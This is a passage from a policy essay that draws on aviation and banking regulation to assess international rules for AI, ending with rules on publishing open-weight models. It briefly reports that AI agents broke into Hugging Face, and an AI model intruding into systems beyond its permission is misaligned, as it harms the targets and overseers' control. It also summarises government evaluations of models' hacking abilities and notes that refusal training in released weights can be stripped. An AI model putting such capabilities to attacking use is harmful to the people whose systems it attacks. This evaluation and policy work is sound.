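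The difference probably exists because nobody governs the airspace over the open ocean. Two aircraft that meet must follow the same rule, but it matters less which rule it is. Over Oman, every aircraft must follow Omani law, so even an unusual Omani rule applies to both pilots. If national differences were allowed over the Atlantic, a Brazilian and a Moroccan aircraft would each follow its own country's rule when they met. Filing those differences would be little help to pilots who have seconds to react and may not know where the other aircraft comes from.

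Countries gave up a good deal of control to get uniform rules over the high seas. When the Council amends Annex 2, the change binds every member's aircraft there, including those of members that voted against it, and no member can opt out by filing a difference. This applies only to Annex 2 and only over the high seas, though, and each country still enforces the rules against its own aircraft.

Article 3 also excludes military, customs and police aircraft from the Convention. When countries write rules for these aircraft, they promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

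### How well countries report their differences

The published record of differences is much less complete than the rules require. ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) reports that more than 70 percent of countries had no effective system for identifying their differences and notifying ICAO of them. That finding comes from audits before ICAO's 2013 Assembly, and more countries have started using the online system since then.

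Later figures are also discouraging, at least for Annex 9, which covers border formalities such as passports and customs. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Frederick, 2018) reports fewer than 50 responses to ICAO's letters about amendments to the annex. A letter solely about reporting stolen passports drew 70 replies from 192 members. By August 2018, 14 of 34 countries in the Americas had not begun to record their position on the annex, and only 3 were fully up to date. Countries may well take more care over annexes that deal directly with safety.

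As Frederick explains, a standard binds a country to the extent that the country has not notified a difference. A country that does not reply therefore appears to comply with every standard, even if it has never checked its regulations. This is a problem because undeclared departures can surprise pilots and foreign regulators, who could have planned around declared ones.

Undeclared differences seem to result more from lack of staff than from concealment. In a paper to ICAO's 2022 Assembly, co-sponsored by Thailand, the United States argued that some standards, such as the one for 25-hour recorders, had start dates that were never achievable worldwide. It suggested introducing some requirements as recommended practices first and turning them into standards later. Richer countries also find filing difficult. At a July 2025 European Civil Aviation Conference workshop on filing, officials from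 15 European countries discussed how to track differences scattered across several government departments (ECAC, 2025).

The draft resolution attached to the American paper notes that the number of notified differences is rising. The total alone doesn't show whether national rules are diverging or countries are reporting their differences more honestly.

Since 1999, ICAO has also directly audited how well each government oversees aviation. Each government's score is the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily, and the world average was a little under 70 percent in the early 2020s. Many countries have too few qualified inspectors. High-scoring countries also tend to have richer airlines, newer aircraft and better airports, so even a strong link between high scores and low accident rates would not prove that better oversight reduces accidents.

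ICAO has little power to act on what it finds. The Council must report breaches of the Convention to the other members, but it cannot fine a country or ground its airlines. If a country's airports or radio services are inadequate, the Council can recommend improvements and agree to pay for some or all of them.

### Enforcement by other countries

The strongest pressure comes from countries that foreign airlines want to fly to. Under Article 6, a scheduled international service needs permission from each country it flies over or into. Article 33 requires countries to recognize each other's certificates only if they meet the minimum standards. Together, these rules give countries with large markets considerable leverage.

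Since 1992, the FAA has rated foreign regulators rather than individual airlines. Category 1 means that a country's regulator meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under American codes. The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, and Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023 after amending its aviation law. In the meantime, American airlines could expand on routes where their Mexican competitors could not.

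The European Commission has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a given regulator oversees. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines. It readmitted some from 2009 and lifted the remaining bans in June 2018. The United States, which had also downgraded Indonesia's safety rating in 2007, restored it in August 2016. For nearly two years, the two authorities disagreed about the same regulator under the same standards.

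ICAO's audits have more effect when other countries act on them. After auditors found a significant safety concern in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

This kind of enforcement has little effect on a country whose airlines do not fly to the United States or Europe. It also depends on the judgement of the governments with the biggest markets, and nobody rates those governments in the same way.

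### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under this system, regulators assume that a certificate from another competent regulator is reliable. In March 2017 the FAA approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, and other regulators accepted that approval after limited checks of their own. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

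In both 737 MAX accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during flight testing. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In October 2019, a review panel with members from ten aviation authorities found that the certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete system. Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA's approval had no easy way to see this gap.

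Filed differences could not have helped prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because nobody had knowingly departed from a standard. Better audit scores for the countries where the aircraft crashed could not have helped either. Indonesia's score had risen from about 45 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2017, a year before the Lion Air crash. Maintenance failures contributed to that accident, but the design flaw came from the United States, which has one of the most respected regulators in the world.

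Each country's right to stop accepting the certificate did work. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the EU on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, the EU's regulator continued its own review and approved it two months later with extra conditions. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

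Relying on another regulator avoids a lot of duplicated work and is usually safe. But the 737 MAX case suggests that the relying country needs enough expertise to question the evidence, and that it has to find out when the product changes after the main safety analysis. The second condition would be harder to meet for AI models, because developers update them far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft.

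### What would carry over to AI

A public record of each country's departures from common standards would suit AI well. It would cost little, require no country to give up its law, and show developers and foreign regulators where rules differ, as the EU's and California's compute thresholds do. Aviation's experience suggests that countries should also have to confirm when they comply, so that silence isn't mistaken for compliance. Some entries would need to be confidential. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) covers nearly every annex, but marks the one on protecting aviation from attack "Not published". Similarly, a country that publicly admitted to weak protection of model weights would help attackers choose a target.

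AI regulation could also borrow aviation's small core of standards that allow no exceptions. Aviation rules forbid national differences only where declaring a difference would not help the people it endangers. The nearest equivalent for AI is a weakest-link requirement. Aviation's exemption for military aircraft would be a worse precedent. An air force can keep its aircraft away from civilian traffic, but intruders could steal model weights from a military laboratory and copy them as easily as any others.

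Countries also adopt aviation standards too slowly for the same pace to suit AI. A country that took ten years to adopt a standard for testing models, as the United States did with recorders, would end up testing for the dangers of models no longer in use. ICAO's Assembly has a policy of amending each annex at most once a year, to give countries time to keep up. Some parts of AI standards would probably need to change more often than that, and others, such as definitions, hardly at all.

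The biggest difference between aviation and AI is the point of entry. A foreign aircraft has to land to do business, and an inspector can meet it at the gate to check its registration marks and papers. Every sanction described above depends on this, from the endorsement on a pilot's licence to the EU's list of banned airlines. A government can put some of the same pressure on a foreign developer that sells access to its model, but published weights cross borders without any official having a chance to refuse them.

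## Banking: minimum standards that countries may exceed

An airline has to land its aircraft in a country to fly passengers there, but a bank can lend to a foreign company without officials in that company's country inspecting the bank. Bank regulators therefore rely less on border checks than on common minimum standards, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes and each government applies to its own banks. Central banks of the leading industrial economies founded the Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, disrupted payments in other countries. Its members now come from 28 jurisdictions with 90 percent of the world's banking assets, according to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*.

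### What the minimum does

A bank's capital is mostly money that shareholders have invested and profits that the bank has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks usually find capital more expensive than borrowing, so a country that lets its banks hold less capital gives them an advantage over foreign rivals. A history by the Basel Committee describes the committee's 1988 accord as an attempt to stop capital standards from eroding and to remove the competitive inequality caused by differing national requirements.

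The accord required capital of at least 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, and the Basel Committee still uses that figure. To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects how risky it is. Take a bank with €100 billion of assets:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of its own government | €20 billion | 0% | €0 |
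| Home loans with large down payments | €40 billion | 25% | €10 billion |
| Loans to companies | €40 billion | 100% | €40 billion |
| Total | €100 billion | | €50 billion |

The bank needs at least 8 percent of €50 billion, which is €4 billion. A buffer of another 2.5 percent brings the total to €5.25 billion. A bank that dips into the buffer can keep operating but must limit dividends and other payouts.

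Without the minimum, a government keen to help its banks compete might accept 6 percent, or €3 billion. A loss of €3.5 billion would then use up all the capital, and creditors, some of them abroad, would bear the remaining €0.5 billion. With the minimum of €4 billion, the bank would still have €0.5 billion left, though it would urgently need more. A more cautious government can demand 12 percent, or €6 billion, without needing anyone's permission.

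### From an agreement to national law

The Basel Committee's decisions "do not have legal force", according to its *Charter*. Members decide by consensus and commit to writing the standards into their own laws by an agreed date, but they may go beyond them. If a country cannot copy a standard literally, it should aim for the closest possible equivalent. The charter is not a treaty, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* points out, but many countries outside the Committee have also adopted its standards.

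The standards apply only to "internationally active" banks, and the Committee lets each country decide which banks qualify. The EU applies its version to banks of every size. In 2014 the United States applied the most advanced rules to 15 "core banks", each with at least $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. These banks held about three-quarters of American banking assets and nearly all of American banks' foreign exposure. Other American banks followed simpler national rules.

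### How countries grade one another

Since 2012 officials from member countries have examined one another's rules. The Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure, which takes about a year:

1. The country compares its own rules with the standards and reports the result.
2. A team of experts from other countries checks the rules line by line, with two people on each part, and lists every shortfall.
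3. The team estimates how much each shortfall matters for financial stability and for fair competition. Where it can, it uses data from banks holding at least 60 percent of the relevant banking assets.
4. The country comments on a draft and may correct its rules before a cut-off date.
5. A second group of officials reviews the draft. The Committee then approves the grades by consensus, without the vote of the country under review, and publishes them with that country's reply.

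A Swiss official led the 2014 review of the United States, with experts from China, Japan, Britain, Sweden, Germany, Italy and the European Commission. The table combines the handbook's current definitions with the grades in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014).

| Grade | Effect of the shortfalls on stability or fair competition | American components with this grade |
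|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | Scope, transitional arrangements, capital buffers, banks' own models for market risk, operational risk, supervisory review, disclosure |
| Largely compliant | Limited | Definition of capital, standard weights for credit risk, banks' own models for credit risk, counterparty risk |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant | Securitisation (loans that banks bundle and sell in slices), standard method for market risk |
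| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standards | None |

The United States received an overall grade of "largely compliant". It might have done worse if its regulators had not proposed amendments to its rules on banks' own credit-risk models in November 2014. The Committee extended the cut-off date to take the amendments into account, and the review team wrote that it would otherwise have taken a more conservative view of that component.

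The EU's overall grade, published the same day, was "materially non-compliant". According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), eight of its 14 components were compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* traces one of the two low grades to the lower risk weights EU law gave to loans to governments and small companies, and the other to its exemption of certain derivatives from a capital charge. In a reply carried by the financial news site Mondo Visione, the European Commission defended the lighter treatment of small companies as a way to keep them supplied with credit.

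The Committee could do little more than publish the grade, and the derivatives exemption is still in EU law. A low grade can embarrass a regulator and help officials who already want to change a rule, but it has less effect when a legislature deliberately departed from the standard.

The reviews also cover only written rules, not whether banks follow them or supervisors enforce them. If an AI agreement used the same method, reviewers would learn whether a country's law requires developers to protect model weights, but not whether any developer's weights are safe.

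### The same rule can give different results

Under Basel rules, large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky a loan is, if their supervisor approves. So two banks can follow the same rule and still hold different amounts of capital against the same loan. The Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) measured how much these amounts differ.

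The study gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a common list of borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default and what share of the money it would lose if that happened. Most of the analysis used only borrowers to which a bank had lent, so the sets of borrowers overlapped but differed from bank to bank. More than half of the 32 banks supplied an estimate for most of the governments and banks on the list.

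The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the share they would lose if the government defaulted spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Governments and large banks rarely default, so the banks had little data on past losses and relied partly on judgement.

The study then calculated how a reported capital ratio of exactly 10 percent would change if each bank replaced its own estimates with the median ones. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio moved by less than one percentage point. The largest fall was 2.2 points, to 7.8 percent, which is below the 8 percent minimum, and the largest rise was 1.8 points. The ratio fell for only two of the other ten banks, so most of these ten had been more cautious than the median. The calculation assumes that each bank treats all its loans to governments,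 banks and companies as it treated the ones on the list, so it gives only a rough idea of the real gaps.

Differences between national rules do not explain most of this spread. The study found few regional patterns, though North American banks generally used higher weights. Even banks under the same regulator can disagree, so making the rule's text more uniform would not have removed the problem.

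The Committee responded in 2017 by agreeing to limit how far a model can lower a bank's requirement. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the bank in the earlier example used a model that cut its risk-weighted assets from €50 billion to €30 billion, the rule would raise them to €36.25 billion, and its minimum capital from €2.4 billion to €2.9 billion. A separate minimum, the leverage ratio, ignores risk weights and requires capital of 3 percent of total exposures. Both rules are crude, but neither depends on the bank's own estimates of risk. AI developers also test their own models, so regulators could set similarly simple minimum requirements that a developer's own evaluations cannot lower.

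### How much lending escapes a stricter rule

Economists have measured how much bank lending escaped stricter rules in Britain. From the 1990s British regulators set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets. The rule covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies under local law. It did not cover branches, which are offices of the foreign bank itself, because their home regulators set their capital requirements, usually at 8 percent. Of the 277 banks in the data, 173 were branches.

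*Does Macropru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) used quarterly figures from 1998 to 2007 and found that when regulators raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a cumulative 6.5 to 7.5 percent. For every 1 percent that the regulated banks cut their lending because of the rules, competing foreign branches that lent to the same industries raised theirs by about 3 percent.

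Branches lent much less in total, so this made up for only part of the cut. If regulated banks lend £100 million and branches lend £10 million, a 1 percent cut by the banks removes £1 million, and a 3 percent rise by the branches restores £0.3 million. Aiyar and colleagues estimated the actual leakage at about 30 percent, and the published version of their paper, *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), puts it at about one-third. They used only the changes in lending that followed from changes in capital requirements, to separate the effect of the rules from other causes, such as a recession.

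The true leakage may have been larger, because the study left out lending from abroad and borrowers who issued bonds instead. But London has an unusually large number of foreign branches, so most countries would probably lose less. In the study, the stricter rule kept about two-thirds of its effect on bank lending without help from other governments, which is better than common warnings about regulatory arbitrage suggest. A one-third leak would be a failure for a requirement that must hold everywhere, such as keeping the weights of a dangerous model secret.

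Making foreign banks operate through either a subsidiary or a branch, but not both, would not have stopped the leak. In a follow-up study in the journal Economic Policy, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that lending moved to competitors as well as between a bank's own subsidiary and branch. They concluded that countries would have to cooperate.

### Reciprocity

Basel III, the set of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, includes a form of such cooperation. Each country sets its own rate for the countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement that it raises when credit is growing too fast and lowers in a downturn. Under reciprocity, other countries make their banks apply that rate to loans in the country that set it.

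According to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, a bank's total buffer is the average of the rates in the places where it lends, in proportion to its lending in each. Take a bank with 70 percent of its relevant loans at home, where the rate is zero, and 30 percent in Britain, where it is 2 percent:

0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.6%

The bank's home regulator enforces the 0.6 percent requirement. The bank must hold 2 percent against its British loans, just as British banks do, so being foreign gives it no advantage. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council likewise tells foreign banks that their loans to Danish borrowers face the same requirement as those of Danish banks.

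Reciprocity makes local variation effective because the buffer requirement depends on where the borrower is, not where the bank is headquartered. Britain can raise its buffer during a British property boom even if Germany sees no reason to raise its own. A country can keep its own rate at zero, but its banks cannot use that rate to undercut competitors when they lend in stricter countries.

The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) explains that reciprocity is mandatory only up to 2.5 percent, and that no authority had yet set a higher rate. Without this limit, a country could impose any cost it liked on foreign banks, and their own regulators would have to enforce it. Australia nevertheless requires its banks to recognise higher foreign rates, and Britain expects its banks to do the same. Reciprocity also covers only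 banks, so a borrower can still turn to a foreign investment fund. The one-third figure for leakage predates the buffer, so it does not show how much lending still escapes.

The same arrangement could work for AI services. Suppose Germany required stricter tests than California for models that advise hospitals. California's regulator could check that a local developer had met the German standard before selling to German hospitals. It could do this more easily than Germany's regulator because the developer's staff and computers are in California. Open-weight models are harder to cover. A borrower's address shows which country's rules apply to a loan, but a downloaded copy of a model has no such address. Once the weights are public, the developer's home regulator also has no sale on which to impose conditions.

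### Two banks that fell outside the rules

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Until 1987 the two subsidiaries had different auditors. No regulator was responsible for the whole group, so BCCI could hide losses and fraud by moving them between countries. Regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991, and depositors around the world lost access to their money.

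In 1992 the Committee responded with minimum standards for supervising international banking groups. A capable home authority must supervise the whole group, and both the home and host countries must consent before a bank opens an office abroad. If a host country finds that a bank's home supervision falls short, it may restrict the bank's operations or refuse it entry. These standards let the country that would suffer the harm act, as the Chicago Convention does by letting countries reject substandard licences. A government could similarly bar a foreign AI developer's services if no authority in the developer's home country supervised it.

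Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets at the end of 2022. A 2018 law and the rules that followed it had exempted American banks of its size and type from two parts of the Basel standards. Its reported capital did not have to reflect unrealised losses on bonds it might sell. It also did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

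The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The Bank of England arranged the sale of the failed bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The panic also spread to Credit Suisse, a much larger bank with long-standing problems, and the Swiss government arranged its rescue on 19 March.

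The exemptions probably made the failure more likely. A Federal Reserve review estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022, and this shortfall might have forced it to act earlier. But most of its unrealised losses were on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and the Basel standards do not count those losses either. The run was also much faster than the one assumed in the liquidity standard. Credit Suisse was subject to the full standards and still needed a rescue.

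The Basel standards apply to internationally active banks, and each country decides which of its banks those are, so the United States did not clearly breach the standards by exempting Silicon Valley Bank. Size thresholds rely on a guess that smaller institutions cannot do much harm abroad, and compute thresholds for AI rely on a similar guess.

### The state of play in 2026

The Committee agreed the last main part of Basel III in December 2017 and wanted it in force by January 2022, then allowed an extra year because of the pandemic. Most of the EU's version has applied since January 2025, but the EU has postponed the market-risk rules to January 2027. Britain's version is due to start on 1 January 2027, except for the rules on banks' own market-risk models, which are due a year later. *The Tower of Basel III*, Grant Thornton's comparison of eight areas of the reform, describes implementation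 across the EU, Britain and the United States as fragmented.

The United States is furthest behind. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that they estimated would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned against the proposal. The regulators never adopted it and issued new proposals on 19 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* reports that the proposed and final rules released since 2025 would together reduce the capital that American banks must hold.

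This may be consistent with the Basel standards, which allow the United States to lower stricter requirements to the minimum. A common minimum does not guarantee other countries the extra safety that a stricter country has provided.

The American delay has already affected other countries. British regulators postponed their rules in January 2025, saying they wanted to see what the United States would do. The EU gave similar reasons for postponing its market-risk rules. Both acted without waiting for banks to leave, because they feared their banks would face stricter rules than American ones.

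The Committee's next reviews, which began in 2025, will put some pressure on the slowest members. A country that has not published final rules on all the revised risk weights by 1 January 2028 will automatically receive the lowest grade until it does.

### When every bank follows the same rule

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that common rules can increase the danger they are supposed to reduce. If regulators everywhere treat an asset as safe, banks everywhere buy it. If the regulators are wrong, the banks all get into trouble at the same time.

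Her strongest example is mortgage securities before 2008. American rules gave ordinary home loans a 50 percent risk weight, so a bank with $100 million of them needed $4 million of capital. If it swapped the loans for top-rated securities backed by similar loans, the weight fell to 20 percent and the requirement to $1.6 million. The Committee's 2004 standards, Basel II, used the same 20 percent weight for such securities. Many banks bought large amounts of them, and the ratings proved a poor guide to the risk.

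National departures from the standards can cause the same problem. American regulators adopted the 20 percent weight in 2001, before the Committee did. The EU's departures made government bonds more attractive to European banks. Countries can also add a different kind of safeguard. The United States had a leverage ratio for decades before Basel III made one a common standard, although it did not prevent the crisis there.

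Romano's argument is stronger against common risk weights than against a common minimum. Two countries that require 8 and 12 percent capital still push their banks toward the same assets if they use the same weights. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a flawed shared safety test, which would mislead every government that relied on it.

She proposes keeping the Basel framework but letting countries ask to depart from it. Other members would review the proposed departure, monitor it if they approved it, and end it if it made the financial system more fragile. The Committee could then compare its own rules with alternatives. But regulators would have to judge in advance which experiments were safe, and the experiments are needed because regulators have failed to judge risk correctly.

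### Complaints from stricter countries

American regulators objected to their low grade on securitisation. The Basel standard of the time relied on credit ratings, and Congress had forbidden regulators to use them after the ratings failed in the crisis. The grade did not reflect that the regulators' replacement formula required more capital on average than the Basel method, or that the Committee was revising its own standard along similar lines.

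The review team's reason was that the American formula, although stricter on average, gave some large banks materially lower requirements than the Basel method. A stricter average does little to protect the creditors of a bank whose requirement falls below the minimum. For the same reason, the handbook treats stricter rules as compliant but does not let them make up for shortfalls elsewhere. Otherwise, a country could offset a dangerous gap with strict rules in an area where its banks do little business.

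AI requirements would need the same rule, so that a country with excellent incident reporting and no protection for model weights does not receive an average grade. But the American case suggests that reviewers should say when a departure may be better than the standard. The published report listed the areas where American rules were stricter in an annex, which probably fewer people read than saw the grade.

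### Bargaining down to the lowest level

Any agreement that needs consensus lets the member that wants the weakest standard veto anything stricter. The 1988 minimum fits this pattern. Aiyar and colleagues note that the Committee set it close to banks' existing capital ratios, so that banks could comply without raising much new capital.

The Committee has sometimes raised its minimums sharply. Before 2008, a bank could meet the standards with common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to only 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Basel III raised this to 4.5 percent, plus the 2.5 percent buffer. But countries agreed to that increase only after a global crisis, and the 2017 compromise followed years of argument between American negotiators who wanted tighter limits on banks' models and European negotiators who wanted looser ones.

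A weak minimum does less damage if countries can exceed it, as British regulators did when they required capital of up to 23 percent. The benefit of exceeding it depends on leakage. Where reciprocity works, a cautious country can protect itself fairly well even if the minimum is low. Where nothing stops the activity from moving abroad or the harm from coming back, the minimum provides most of the protection, so a low one is a serious failure.

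## Rules on releasing, securing and safeguarding dangerous models

A government can set conditions on publishing a dangerous model's weights, require the developer to protect them from theft, and require safeguards that stop customers from misusing the model. These rules are all meant to prevent the same harms, chiefly biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ in how much protection each still provides when another country has no such rule.

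### After one country allows publication

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Nvidia offered its own version, which Hugging Face's engineers used to respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Stanciuc's *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026). None of these users needed Z.ai's consent, and an order from Beijing to withdraw the model would not have affected their copies.

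When a model's weights pass to a new owner, its safeguards remain only if the new owner wants them to. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can often reverse that training easily. Other common protections, such as filters and bans on suspicious users, run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a private copy. A licence adds little protection. Z.ai published its next model, GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and pass it on. A stricter licence would mainly restrain people who are willing to follow it.

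The copies also spread widely. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in August. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report on Chinese open-weight models that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

Publishing a model that can help with a serious attack therefore fails all three tests for letting countries set their own rules, because the harm crosses borders, other governments cannot block private copies, and nobody can recall them. The remaining questions are which models are dangerous enough to matter and which countries could publish one.

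### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models have so far been closed, which gives defenders some warning before open models catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the warning time by finding a closed model that performs about as well as an open one and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

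Other evaluators get similar but not identical answers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares scores on an index of hacking tests. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across all abilities since January 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, eight months behind overall. The latest British figure comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

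| Evaluator | Open model | Ability tested | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All abilities | 6 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All abilities | 8 months |
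| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three harder simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

The gap has been fairly stable during 2026, but the abilities of open models have changed a great deal. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, four days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, on any of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models did so on 20.

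Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could attack a small and poorly defended company on its own if someone gave it a way in. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on networks with stronger defences. The simulations lack defenders who fight back, and neither model completed the hardest one.

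Open models can also shorten the time software makers have for repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

These figures provide little evidence about biological abilities. UK AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about any ability other than hacking, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were right. A government that wants a publication rule for biological risks therefore has much weaker public evidence about when open models will reach the dangerous level than it has for hacking risks.

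### Which countries a publication rule must cover

For models above some level of danger, a rule on publishing weights works only if every country able to build them adopts it. Below that level, a government that forbids publication gives up the benefits of open models without protecting anyone, because people can download similar models from abroad. Even above it, a new release adds much danger only if the model is more useful to an attacker than the models already public.

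A cheaper model could add to the danger even without new abilities, because price affects how useful a model is to an attacker. UK AISI estimated that one long run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker with $85 could try it about 70 times.

Only countries whose developers are near the frontier can undermine a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models. Suppose a closed model first reaches the danger level in January, the best open-weight developers are six months behind, and the best developer in a third country is two years behind. The closed developer's government would need to enforce the rule from January, and the open-weight developers' governments from July. For two years, the third country could let its companies publish anything they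 can make without weakening the rule.

With today's gaps, the rule depends mainly on the United States and China, and perhaps on a few others such as France, home of Mistral AI. That makes it much less likely to fail than a rule that needs every country.

The list of countries able to build dangerous models could grow faster than training costs suggest, because a developer can start from someone else's weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, a well-funded developer in another country could have tried the same. A model published just below the danger level can therefore enable other countries to build one above it, which is a reason to set the level with some margin.

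Current national rules come nowhere near a common limit:

- **European Union.** The AI Act spares open-source general-purpose models some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.
- **United States.** In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A voluntary White House framework now reviews some closed models for cyber risk, but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not forbid them to publish weights.
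- **China.** The filing duty applies to public services inside China, so it does not clearly cover a developer that only posts weights for others to download. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent.

Chinese developers have taken some steps of their own. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is short compared with a gap of several months. Japan's AI safety institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

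Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed hacking data from the training set before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The British results suggest that the model still had plenty of hacking ability, perhaps because much of it comes from general programming skill. A publication rule should therefore require tests of the finished model and not rely on what its developer removed from the training data.

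### The case for open models

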